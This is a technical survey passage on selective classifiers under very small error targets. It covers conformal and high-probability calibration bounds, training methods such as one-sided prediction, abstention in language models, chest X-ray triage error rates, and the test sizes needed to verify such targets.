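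Wang, Ye and colleagues' remedy does give a guarantee for finite samples, but it needs a threshold that is already safe with room to spare. The room, η, is the coverage at that threshold multiplied by the gap between ε and its conditional error. The designer may then move down the ranking by at most h places, where

(1 − ε) h ≤ (n + 1) η (1 − q)

and q is an upper bound on the chance that the safe threshold looks unsafe on the calibration set. Suppose that the limit is 1% and that the safe threshold answers 40% of inputs with a conditional error of 0.5%. Then η is 0.2%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the method cannot move down even one place. With 10,000 it can move 18 places, which adds less than 0.2% of inputs. The designer also needs separate labelled data to establish η.

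Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, avoid the difficulty by deciding which inputs to accept before using any labels. They set the acceptance cut-off from the confidence scores of the calibration cases and the new input together. This treats all the cases alike, so the accepted ones remain exchangeable and ordinary conformal risk control applies to them. The method then adjusts how many labels the system gives for each accepted input. Adding labels to a set never makes it less likely to contain the right one, so the loss is monotone again. However, the system may have to answer with several labels, and it has to recompute its cut-offs for each new input. A faster version that reuses the cut-offs gives a high-probability guarantee instead.

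### Conditional guarantees for the set in hand

To get a guarantee for one particular calibration set, the designer can compute an upper confidence bound, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, on the conditional error at each threshold and keep a threshold only if its bound is within the target. If a threshold accepts 600 calibration cases and 1 is wrong, the bound is the error rate at which 1 or fewer mistakes in 600 would have probability δ. For δ = 5% that rate is 0.8%, so the threshold meets a 1% limit.

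This calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A designer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best has to divide δ among them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv did this in 2017 with a binary search, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies to identifying molecules from mass spectra. The search starts in the middle of the confidence ranking. It tries a lower threshold if the bound there is within the target and a higher one if not, halving the range each time. With 1,000 cases it tests at most 10 thresholds, so each gets a tenth of δ. At δ = 5%, the threshold with one mistake in 600 then has a bound of 1.2% and fails, while one with no mistakes in 600 has a bound of 0.9% and passes. The search may also miss a lower threshold that would have passed, because conditional error can rise and fall as the threshold is lowered.

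*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) instead tests every threshold on a grid. The designer fixes the grid before seeing the calibration results, gives each of its m thresholds a failure probability of δ/m, and takes the lowest threshold that passes. With probability at least 1 − δ, either no threshold passes or the chosen one has a conditional error within the target. A finer grid offers more choice but makes each test harder to pass. With 100 thresholds and δ = 5%, 600 accepted cases with no mistakes still give an upper bound of 1.3% on the error, which is too high for a 1% limit.

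The theorem depends on both precautions, but Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm omits them. It tries every calibration score as a threshold and uses the full δ each time, so a system built from it would lack the theorem's guarantee.

The type of bound also makes a large difference. Zhou and Wang compared Clopper–Pearson with Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that does not adjust for how rare the errors are. With 200 calibration cases, a 10% limit and a detector that would be wrong on 10% of inputs if it answered everything, Clopper–Pearson allowed an average coverage of 54.5%, while Hoeffding allowed none. Both were cautious, as none of the 2,700 simulated runs of the rules with a guarantee broke its limit, although a δ of 10% would have permitted about 270 failures.

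Despite that caution, high-probability bounds are better when the system will answer very few inputs. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) recommends them for small groups of patients or rules that select hardly anyone. A method that usually selects nobody can meet a limit on the false discovery rate even if its rare selections are poor, whereas a high-probability bound applies to the error rate among the selected patients, however few there are.

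## How is a classifier trained for high coverage at low raw error?

Calibration can hold any classifier to a raw error limit, but how many inputs the classifier can answer within that limit depends on how it was trained. Ordinary training optimizes accuracy on every input, including those the classifier will later decline. Along with their case for limiting raw error, Gangrade and colleagues proposed one-sided prediction, which searches directly for large regions of inputs that contain few mistakes.

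### One region per class

The method starts from the decision regions S₁ to S_K, one for each of K classes. The full problem is

maximise P(S₁) + … + P(S_K)

subject to P(X ∈ S₁, Y ≠ 1) + … + P(X ∈ S_K, Y ≠ K) ≤ ε

and no two regions overlap

Since raw errors add up, the designer can divide the error allowance ε among the classes, limiting class k's errors to αₖε, where the αₖ add up to at most 1. A search over all possible splits then finds the same best regions as before. At the best split, allowing one more error adds the same amount of coverage in every class. If one more wrong "7" allowed 50 more answers and one more wrong "1" allowed 200, the designer could raise coverage by moving some of the allowance from "7" to "1".

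The overlap rule is harder to handle, because whether region 3 may take in an input depends on what region 8 contains. Gangrade and colleagues simply drop it. Write Tₖ for a region that may overlap others. Each class now has a problem of its own:

maximise P(Tₖ) subject to P(X ∈ Tₖ, Y ≠ k) ≤ αₖε

This is "one-sided" because the limit counts only members of other classes that fall inside the region. Members of class k that fall outside it reduce coverage but don't count as errors.

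In the earlier example, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and class 1 has probability x. The region for class 1 is an interval of length s at the upper end, and the errors in it amount to s²/2 of all inputs. Each class gets half the error allowance ε, so s²/2 = ε/2 and s = √ε. The region for the other class is an interval of the same length at the lower end. Together the two intervals cover 2√ε of all inputs, which is the best possible coverage, and they don't meet until ε reaches 25%.

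### What the overlap can cost

In general the regions may overlap, and the system has to give each shared input a single label. This loses little coverage, and the proof only requires counting. Let m be the number of regions that contain an input.

1. The input has one true class, so at most one of the m regions is right about it and at least m − 1 are wrong.
2. The average number of wrong regions per input is the sum of the one-sided errors, which the limits keep to at most ε.
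3. An overlapping input has m ≥ 2, and then m is at most 2(m − 1), or twice the number of wrong regions. Counting every overlapping input once for each region that contains it therefore gives a total of at most 2ε.

The sizes of the Tₖ add up to at least the best attainable coverage C, because dropping a rule can't lower the best total. Assigning each shared input to one region reduces that sum by at most 2ε, so the final coverage is at least C − 2ε. Raw error stays within the limit because the assignment only removes inputs from regions.

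Gangrade and colleagues prove the 2ε bound, which is looser than necessary. The sum counts an input in m regions m times, but the system keeps it once. The loss for that input is m − 1, which is at most the number of regions that misclassify it, so the total loss is at most ε. The overlap itself is also at most ε, because step 3 counted each overlapping input at least twice.

One-sided prediction can lose ε of coverage. Suppose 90% of inputs have no noise and the other 10% are equally likely to belong to either of two classes. Under a raw error limit of 1%, the best system answers all the clean inputs plus noisy inputs amounting to 2% of the total, for 92% coverage. One-sided prediction allows each class 0.5% error, so each class's region can include noisy inputs amounting to 1% of the total. If both regions include the same noisy inputs, coverage is 91%.

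Losing one point of coverage out of 92 hardly matters. The loss is at most a fraction ε/C of the attainable coverage C, and ε/C is also the conditional error of the best system when it uses its whole error allowance. The relaxation therefore gives up only a small share of coverage when the best system's answers are reliable, but it can give up a large share when attainable coverage is so small that it is close to ε. If every input were a coin toss, a 1% raw error limit would allow 2% coverage, and the overlap could remove half of it.

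### From regions to a neural network

The argument so far assumes that the designer can find the best region for each class. In practice, Gangrade and colleagues train a neural network with one output fₖ(x) per class, and define region k as the set of inputs where fₖ exceeds a threshold.

Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's weights, and a count of errors doesn't, so the paper uses logarithmic losses instead. For members of class k, the loss is −log fₖ(x), which is large when the region for class k excludes the input. For all other inputs, it is −log(1 − fₖ(x)), which is large when the region includes the input. Strictly, the first loss should be averaged over all inputs, since coverage includes wrong answers too, but that made training unstable. The paper averages it only over members of the class, which by the paper's analysis can reduce coverage by another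 ε.

Solving the K problems separately would take K networks and a search over every combination of allowances. Trying 30 allowances for each of ten classes would mean 30¹⁰ combinations. The classes therefore share one network up to its last layer, and a softmax function turns the K outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1, which puts them on a common scale. Training then works on one combined expression:

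sum over k of [ Lₖ + λₖ(Cₖ − φₖ) + μφₖ ]

Lₖ is the average loss on members of class k, and Cₖ is the average loss on non-members. φₖ is the allowance for class k, in units of that loss. The Lagrange multiplier λₖ is the penalty per unit of loss above the allowance. It rises while Cₖ is above φₖ and falls while Cₖ is below, so training puts more weight on any class that accepts too many non-members. Training adjusts the network's weights and the allowances to lower the expression, and the multipliers to raise it. Only μ, the penalty per unit of allowance, has to be set by hand. When training has settled, every λₖ should equal μ, because otherwise changing a φₖ would still lower the total. The best split meets the same condition, with the penalty equal across classes.

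Training starts from an ordinary trained classifier. It updates the last layer in every pass through the data but the shared layers only in every twentieth pass, to preserve the features those layers have already learned.

The finished system picks the class with the largest output and answers if that output is at least t, a threshold shared by all classes. Gangrade and colleagues trained networks with 30 values of μ, tried 100 thresholds on each, and kept the combination of network and threshold with the highest coverage among those whose raw error on validation data was at most ε. This is the "obvious rule" of the previous section applied to 3,000 candidates, so it has no guarantee. On CIFAR-10, where the validation set had 5,000 images, a 0.5% target allowed up to 25 mistakes.

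The common scale also nearly removes the overlap. Two positive numbers that sum to at most 1 can't both be above 0.5, so no input can be in two regions when t is above 0.5. The thresholds chosen for a 0.5% error target were between 0.89 and 0.98.

### Softmax thresholding, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers

Softmax thresholding is the simplest alternative. The developer trains an ordinary classifier and accepts a prediction when its largest softmax output is high enough. The same network can be used for every error target. One-sided prediction uses the same kind of rule to accept predictions, so the two methods differ only in how they train the network.

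*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) introduced a network that learns when to abstain. The network has three output heads. One predicts the label, and another scores whether to accept the input. The third, used only in training, predicts labels for all inputs, because otherwise the network would fit one part of the data before it had learned useful features. The training loss is the average loss on accepted inputs plus a penalty if coverage falls below a chosen level, so each coverage level needs its own network. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare training for a set coverage level to preparing for an exam in which students choose five questions out of ten. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies everything.

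Deep Gamblers, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, adds one extra output for abstention and treats classification as betting on a horse race. The loss for an input with true class y is

−log( p_y + p_abstain / o )

where o is the payoff for a winning bet. With o = 2, probability placed on abstention counts half as much as probability placed on the right class. A low payoff encourages caution, and a payoff above the number of classes makes abstaining pointless. After training, a threshold on the abstention output sets the coverage.

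### The low-error results

Gangrade and colleagues compared the four methods on three sets of images: CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers) and Cats & Dogs. The experiments are about five years old and used ResNet-32, which was a small network even then. The table gives coverage at a raw error target of 0.5%, and its last column gives the range of the four methods' raw errors on the test images.

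| Dataset | Test images | One-sided prediction | Softmax thresholding | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Raw errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 64.1% | 59.3% | 57.6% | 57.8% | 0.48–0.53% |
| SVHN | 26,000 | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 81.6% | 0.49–0.51% |
| Cats & Dogs | 5,000 | 78.7% | 73.2% | 70.5% | 74.5% | 0.46–0.49% |

One-sided prediction had the highest coverage on all three datasets, with a lead of 4.8 points over softmax thresholding on CIFAR-10. Its raw error there was 0.51% at 64.1% coverage, so its conditional error, the error rate among the answers it gave, was 0.51% / 64.1%, or about 0.8%. At a 2% target, its lead on CIFAR-10 was 5.5 points, but its lead on SVHN shrank to 0.1 points.

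Several test errors exceed the target by 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points, but chance could easily explain differences this small. A raw error of 0.51% on 10,000 images is 51 mistakes, with a standard error of about 0.07 points. The standard error is about 0.04 points for SVHN and 0.10 for Cats & Dogs. These test sets are too small to distinguish a true raw error of 0.5% from one of 0.55%.

The same noise affects the coverages. On CIFAR-10, the coverage of one-sided prediction rose 9.9 points between the 0.5% and 1% error targets, so 0.07 points of error correspond to about 1.4 points of coverage. The 4.8-point lead is probably real, but the published tables do not report the spread over repeated training runs.

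The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Geifman and El-Yaniv had used VGG-16, a larger network, on the same CIFAR-10 test images, as had Liu and colleagues. Both groups reported conditional error at fixed coverage, and the raw errors for VGG-16 below follow from those figures.

| Method and network | Error when answering everything | Coverage | Conditional error | Raw error |
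|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax thresholding, ResNet-32 | 9.58% | 59.3% | 0.89% | 0.53% |
| One-sided prediction, ResNet-32 | 9.74% | 64.1% | 0.80% | 0.51% |
| Softmax thresholding, VGG-16 | 6.79% | 75% | 0.63% | 0.47% |
| SelectiveNet, VGG-16 | 6.79% | 75% | 0.48% | 0.36% |
| Deep Gamblers, VGG-16 | 6.12% | 75% | 0.52% | 0.39% |

Plain softmax thresholding on the better network covers 75% of inputs, 11 points more than one-sided prediction on the weaker network, at a slightly lower raw error. Switching to the better network raised softmax coverage by almost 16 points, about three times the gain from one-sided prediction.

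The two tables also disagree about the older methods. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers beat softmax thresholding in their inventors' hands and lost to it on CIFAR-10 in Gangrade and colleagues' tests, despite a wide search over settings. They suggest that the older methods never offered a meaningful improvement. It's also possible that both depend on the network and the tuning. Liu and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results with a payoff of 2.2, while the Deep Gamblers figures in the first table come from a search between 1 and 2. (A coarser search between 1 and 10 did worse.)

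### Better rejection, or a better classifier?

A method that learns to abstain can raise coverage in two ways. It can pick out likely mistakes more accurately, or its training can produce a classifier that makes fewer mistakes even without abstaining. In the second case, the developer could discard the learned rejection rule and keep the classifier.

Liu and colleagues suspected the second explanation for their own method, Deep Gamblers. They argue that its core is a better internal representation of the images rather than the learned rejection score. When it answered everything, their network did have a lower error rate than the ordinary one, 6.12% against 6.79%. At 70% coverage, where its raw error was about 0.3%, it no longer had an advantage over softmax thresholding.

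Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, tested the idea by taking networks trained with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, ignoring the learned rejection scores, and thresholding the largest softmax output instead. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the softmax scores generally did better. SelectiveNet's own score broke down at 10–20% coverage, which a strict error target on hard data may require. On CIFAR-10, however, Deep Gamblers' own score beat softmax at 70–75% coverage, though they call the difference marginal. They concluded that the training methods' gains came from producing classifiers that generalise better.

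Geifman and El-Yaniv's results only partly support the exam analogy. When they took a SelectiveNet trained for 90% coverage and moved its threshold to give 80%, its conditional error was 0.79%, no worse than the 0.86% of a network trained for 80%. At 70% coverage, specialised training did seem to help, giving a conditional error of 0.32% rather than 0.51%.

The broadest comparison, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024), tested 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. No method was clearly best, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison included only methods that fix coverage, so it left out one-sided prediction.

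Neither explanation fully fits one-sided prediction. It has no separate rejection score to discard, and it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary classifier when both answered everything, so its gain must come from a better ordering of inputs by confidence. But the gain may have little to do with aiming at a small error. On CIFAR-10, the same value of μ was best for all 20 error targets between 0.5% and 10%, so the systems differed only in their thresholds. The network also had extra training after starting as an ordinary classifier, and Gangrade and colleagues report no control for the extra training.

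### The same question in language models

Developers can also train a language model to say "I don't know". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared this with leaving the model alone and withholding answers that get a low confidence score. They split the effect of any abstention method into two parts, which in terms of raw error are

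raw error = original error − net share of questions corrected − share of questions rightly withheld

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After abstention training, it declines 30 questions, 25 of which it would have got wrong, and it also corrects 4 more answers than it spoils. The raw error is 40 − 25 − 4 = 11%. Using a confidence score to abstain equally well, without changing any answers, would leave a raw error of 15%.

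The main comparison used a model trained with TruthRL, which gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. TruthRL and the confidence scores were compared at the same coverage, on three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a simple score based on the probability of the answer's words, and 84.6% for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. TruthRL had lower overall error because it answered better, with a net gain in right answers equal to about 5% of the answers it gave.

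Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and added the confidence score afterwards. At equal coverage, the accuracy training reduced conditional error in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average. When the score came from a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations, this method had a mean conditional error 1.5 points below TruthRL's. That advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and the method did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two.

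Accuracy training also often made the models' own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, particularly in Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier that reads activations held up better because the researchers refitted it after the training. A developer who improves a model but keeps its old confidence score could lose some of the benefit.

These studies favour improving the classifier first, then choosing a good confidence score, and testing a special training loss as an extra. However, the language-model evidence comes from a different range of errors. Most of the conditional errors were between 5% and 40%, and the lowest in the main comparison was 2.1% at 46% coverage, a raw error of about 1%. Under a raw limit of 0.1%, a system tested on 10,000 inputs can accept at most ten mistakes, so its coverage depends on how highly it ranks its eleventh most confident mistake. A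 model can become much more accurate on average without changing that mistake's rank.

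## Where do very small error targets come from, and what stops a classifier from reaching them?

A very small error target usually starts as a number of mistakes. If an operator can tolerate k wrong answers while N inputs arrive, the raw error target is

ε = k / N

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Moscow in which three AI products sorted 575,549 chest X-rays from routine check-ups in five months, or about 3,800 a day. At that volume, a health service that could tolerate one missed abnormality a day would need a raw limit of about 0.027%.

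The target shrinks further when one case needs several answers. Suppose a machine reads a five-digit number from each form, one digit at a time, and at most one form in 1,000 may get a wrong number. Raw errors add up across the five digits, so the designer can guarantee this limit by keeping the raw error on each digit to at most 0.02%.

Error targets are often set by comparison with the people the classifier would replace. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), an AI tool flagged 99.1% of abnormal chest X-rays, while radiologists' reports had caught 72.3%. Plesner, who led that study and a larger one in 2024, still wants a target stricter than human performance. HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray* reports that in the later study, the AI had critical misses in 2.2% of cases and the radiologists in 1.1%. Plesner thinks the difference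 probably arises because radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account and the AI does not. *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a common belief that a medical AI must be right every time, so that even an error rate of 0.05% has to fall to zero.

### Which error the chest X-ray studies count

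*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) collects the results of 11 studies in which software clears normal chest X-rays and passes the rest to a radiologist. An error here is an abnormal X-ray that the software cleared. The table gives all three calculated error rates for three of these studies, and the raw and conditional errors for the Moscow trial.

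| Setting | Scans | Coverage | Errors | Raw error | Conditional error | Class-conditional error (abnormal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, check-ups | 575,549 | 54.8% | 411 | 0.071% | 0.13% | Unknown |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 0.057% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| India, several sites | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 33% |
| Denmark, hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 | 0.65% | 7.7% | 0.9% |

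Only 0.3% of the Indian system's scans were abnormal, so it would just meet a raw limit of 0.1% even though it missed a third of the abnormal ones. In the Danish sample, where 72% of scans were abnormal, the tool missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal scans, but one in 13 of the scans it cleared was abnormal.

The Moscow trial's headline figure is a raw error of 0.05%, which counts only the 290 clinically significant misses. The review gives the same trial a sensitivity of 99.9%, but this assumes that all 260,058 flagged scans were truly abnormal. If 5% of all the scans had a clinically significant abnormality, the 290 misses would be 1% of those abnormal scans.

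Plesner's 2024 study set its targets as class-conditional errors, and its tool could clear fewer scans at smaller targets. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, the tool could clear 52.7% of unremarkable scans when it missed 2% of the remarkable ones, 47.1% when it missed 1%, and only 24.5% when it missed 0.1%. Halving the error from 2% to 1% reduced the share cleared by 5.6 percentage points, and the next tenfold cut reduced it by another 22.6.

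### Below the best possible error of a classifier that always answers

A selective classifier can go below the Bayes risk, the average of the local error r(x) over all inputs, by abstaining on the inputs where r(x) is highest.

Some handwritten marks could be a 1 or a 7, no matter who reads them. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed a test of 58,646 handwritten digits for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Geist labelled the first 10,000 himself. He declined 1.22% of them as ambiguous and got 0.35% of the rest wrong. They estimate that he would have been wrong on about 1.45% of all the images if he had guessed the ambiguous ones at random, and perhaps 0.96% if he had guessed between the two likeliest digits each time.

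When the data contain no noise, abstention can in principle eliminate errors. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) summarises a 2010 result by El-Yaniv and Wiener for a learner that chooses among finitely many candidate rules, one of which is correct. The learner keeps every rule that fits all the training data and answers only when the remaining rules agree. The correct rule is always among them, so an answer can't be wrong. As the training data grow, coverage approaches 100%.

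### Coverage as the target approaches zero

With noise, a target close to zero leaves room for little except the clean inputs. Take any level of local error t. Accepted inputs with a local error above t produce errors at a rate above t, so under a raw limit of ε they can make up at most ε/t of all inputs. Therefore

coverage ≤ P(r(X) ≤ t) + ε/t

With a target of 0.01% and t = 1%, coverage can be at most one percentage point higher than the share of inputs with a local error of at most 1%. If t = √ε, the right-hand side approaches P(r(X) = 0), the share of inputs with no noise, as ε shrinks to zero. That share is zero in the earlier example where the input is uniform between 0 and 1. A conditional limit is at least as strict, so the same ceiling on coverage applies. Neither a better model nor more training data can raise that ceiling.

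More information about each case can lower the average local error, because local error depends on what the input x includes. For *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans* (Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy, 2025), two radiologists re-read the 411 scans that the Moscow products had wrongly cleared, this time with the patients' records. For 198 of the 290 clinically significant misses, the records or earlier scans held information that could have changed the result. Of the 188 patients with a missed infiltrate (a hazy patch that may be pneumonia), 161 had symptoms of an acute respiratory illness and typical sounds in the lungs. In nine cases the software had correctly marked the infiltrate on an earlier scan. A better model might have found some of the abnormalities from the image alone, so not all of these misses count as noise. But adding the records to x could only lower the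 average local error or leave it the same.

### Confident mistakes

In real systems, confident mistakes usually keep the error above the noise limit. A threshold removes a mistake only by also removing every answer with lower confidence. If mistakes amounting to 0.2% of all inputs share the highest confidence score, no threshold brings the raw error below 0.2% unless the system declines every input.

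Geist and Wilkinson's study contains early evidence of such floors. More than 40 systems took part in the conference behind the test, and most supplied a confidence score for each digit. Geist and Wilkinson plotted conditional error against the reject rate R, and found that one formula fitted nearly all the curves for reject rates up to 15%. Multiplied by coverage, it gives the raw error:

raw error = floor + (E − floor) × exp(−R/ρ)

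E is the error rate when the system answers everything, and ρ sets how quickly rejection removes mistakes. The most accurate entry, OCRSYS, had E = 1.55% and a fitted floor of 1.34%, so rejection hardly helped it. Another entry, AEG, had E = 3.47% and a floor of 0.11%. The two were level at a reject rate of about 5%. At 15%, AEG's raw error was down to about 0.3% while that of OCRSYS was still 1.34%. A designer with a raw limit of 0.5% could use AEG at 89% coverage, but could not use OCRSYS at any threshold in the measured range, although it made fewer than half as many mistakes when both answered everything. (For systems whose curves were still falling at 15%, the fitted floor is an extrapolation.)

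Rejection under this formula is also inefficient. With perfect ranking, AEG could have removed all its mistakes by rejecting 3.47% of the images. But only about 64% of the first images it rejected were mistakes, and by the time it had rejected 10% of the images, the chance that the next one was a mistake had fallen to about 10%. In general, this chance falls in proportion to the mistakes still above the floor. Geist and Wilkinson found this pattern, with similar efficiency, in 23 of 26 systems, even though their error rates at full coverage differed by a factor of more than five. One other system seemed to reject far more efficiently, but only because its developers had deliberately given an impossible label to 90% of the images it rejected, guaranteeing that those answers were wrong.

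Noise can't explain most of these errors. At the reject rate Geist chose, his conditional error was less than a quarter of the lowest any machine achieved, so most of the machines' mistakes were on digits that a person could read. However, this comparison rests on a single reader.

A second model can catch some confident mistakes if it makes different ones. Bazhin and colleagues sent each of the 411 wrongly cleared Moscow scans to another of the three products. Product 3 caught 130 of the 358 that the other two missed, but product 2 caught none of the 53 that product 3 missed. The researchers had set every product to a nominal sensitivity of 100%, so a second reading would have caught nearly all the mistakes if they had been independent. Catching 130 lowers the raw error from 0.071% to 0.049%, though the paper gives 0.052%, which corresponds to 112 catches. The researchers expect the second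 reading to make the sorting up to 15–20% less efficient, because each product also flags normal scans that the other would have cleared.

### The gap to perfect ranking

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) ask why real systems fall short of perfect ranking. Suppose a classifier would be right on 90% of inputs if it answered everything. A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would let it answer that 90% with no errors, and every additional answer would be wrong. Rabanser notes in the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) that a system reaches this ideal only if its score completely separates right answers from wrong ones.

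The gap is the accuracy of the ideal system's answers minus that of the real system's answers at the same coverage. For this classifier, the gap equals the conditional error at any coverage up to 90%. Rabanser and Papernot show that five parts together put an upper limit on the gap.

| Part | Meaning | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Average local error of the accepted inputs | The gap was larger on noisier data |
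| Capacity | Extra errors because the classifier does not pick the best label | Larger models reduced the gap |
| Ranking | Extra errors because the score accepts the wrong inputs | Ensembles reduced the gap most |
| Finite data | Chance variation, which shrinks like 1/√n with n test cases | Not tested separately |
| Remaining causes | Imperfect training, changed inputs, tied scores | The gap grew as images became more corrupted |

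The parts overlap, so they don't show each cause's share of the errors. Suppose a system answers half its inputs with a conditional error of 3%, and even the best labels for those inputs would be wrong on 1%. Noise then accounts for 1 percentage point and capacity for 2, which add up to the full 3%. If a better score could have found a different half of the inputs with an error of only 0.5%, the ranking part adds another 2.5 points and brings the total to 5.5, because it counts errors already included under noise and capacity.

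The table also corrects the published formula for capacity. Suppose every input has a 40% chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier always answers "class 1". At 40% coverage the gap is 60%, but the noise, capacity and ranking parts as printed add up to only 40%. Measuring capacity as the classifier's extra error over the best label adds the missing 20 points.

To test the effect of model capacity, Rabanser and Papernot compared a small network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on two sets of photographs. The more expressive networks came closer to the ideal. They also compared two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Moving from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the gap to the ideal, averaged over all coverages, from 0.107 to 0.082.

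To study the effect of noise, they split the exam questions by how closely people and language models agreed on the answers. The smaller model's average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the quarter they call noisiest. This split probably exaggerates the effect of noise, because models may also disagree with people on questions that are clear but hard.

In the ranking experiments on confidence scores, temperature scaling made the models' probabilities more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. It divides all of a network's raw outputs by the same number, which can't change the inputs' confidence ranking when there are two classes and rarely changes it much when there are more. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, helped slightly.

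They also trained a small network to predict a model's mistakes from its internal features, to see whether those features held ranking information that the model's confidence had missed. On CIFAR-10, the small network was barely better than the model's confidence. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object instead of ten, it was much better than ordinary softmax scores but only slightly better than ensembles. A developer can run the same check, and if the small network predicts mistakes better than the confidence score does, its output may be a better score to use.

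These results are only indirectly relevant to very small error targets, because most of them average the gap over every coverage, as AURC does for conditional error. A change that improves the average may not affect the few most confident mistakes.

### What current language models reach

Research on language models often sets error targets far above 1%. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), for example, sorts text in several languages, sends uncertain cases to people, and limits the raw error in each language to 10%.

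Some current models can't meet a conditional limit of even 5%. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested gpt-6-luna in 15 languages on XNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. No threshold brought the observed conditional error down to 5% in any language. When the model answered the most confident half of the questions, 8% of its answers were wrong in English and 29% in Urdu. A conditional limit of 1% would therefore make it decline every question. It could still meet a raw limit of 1% in English by answering a random quarter of that confident half, even though 8% of those answers would be wrong.

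The same model did much better on MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant. At 50% coverage, it made no observed mistakes in English, but 9% of its answers in Albanian were wrong. So whether a model can reach 1% error depends heavily on the task and the language.

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), six open models judged whether content was harmful. All six were right on more than half the items, so with perfect ranking each could have answered half of them without a mistake. When they answered half, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, still got 4.4% of its answers wrong, a raw error of 2.2%. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, got 33.2% wrong.

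A better confidence score can let a model answer many more questions at the same error target, without any retraining. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With a score based on the average likelihood of the words in an answer, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions at a conditional error of 10%. With a score based on the model's check of its own answers, it could answer 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, self-checking still beat the average likelihood, but the summed likelihood, which is as simple to compute as the average, did better than both.

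## How much evidence does a very small error target need?

A classifier that gets 100 test cases right may still be wrong on 3% of inputs, so that result is almost no evidence that it meets an error target of 0.1%. Testing a finished classifier against such a target takes thousands of cases, and training one that meets it can take far more.

### Testing a finished classifier

Suppose the developer has fixed the classifier and its threshold, and the test cases are independent draws from the inputs it will receive. If its raw error is exactly ε, each case avoids an accepted error with probability 1 − ε, and n cases all avoid one with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tester wants that probability to be at most 5%:

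(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

For a small target ε, the test needs about 3/ε cases, so a target ten times smaller needs ten times as many. Completing the test without errors establishes the target with 95% confidence, meaning that a classifier whose overall error exceeds ε would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

The tester can also allow a few errors in a longer test.

| Errors allowed | Cases for ε = 1% | Cases for ε = 0.1% | Cases for ε = 0.01% |
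|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 105,128 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 16,959 | 169,619 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If someone plans for 2,995 cases, finds an error and then extends the test to 4,742, the classifier has had two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

Good classifiers often fail the shortest test, which uses 2,995 cases and allows no errors. A classifier with a raw error of 0.05%, half the target, passes it only 22% of the time, but passes the 16,959-case test, which allows ten errors, 77% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing the shortest test, a classifier would need a raw error of about 0.007%, roughly a thirteenth of the target.

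Trying several candidates also requires more cases, because each gets only a share of the 5% chance of a false pass. With m candidates, the formula becomes ln(0.05/m) / ln(1 − ε). At a target of 0.1%, ten candidates require 5,296 clean cases and a hundred require 7,598. The 3,000 combinations of network and threshold that Gangrade and colleagues compared would require 10,997. The number grows only with the logarithm of m, so widening the search adds relatively few cases.

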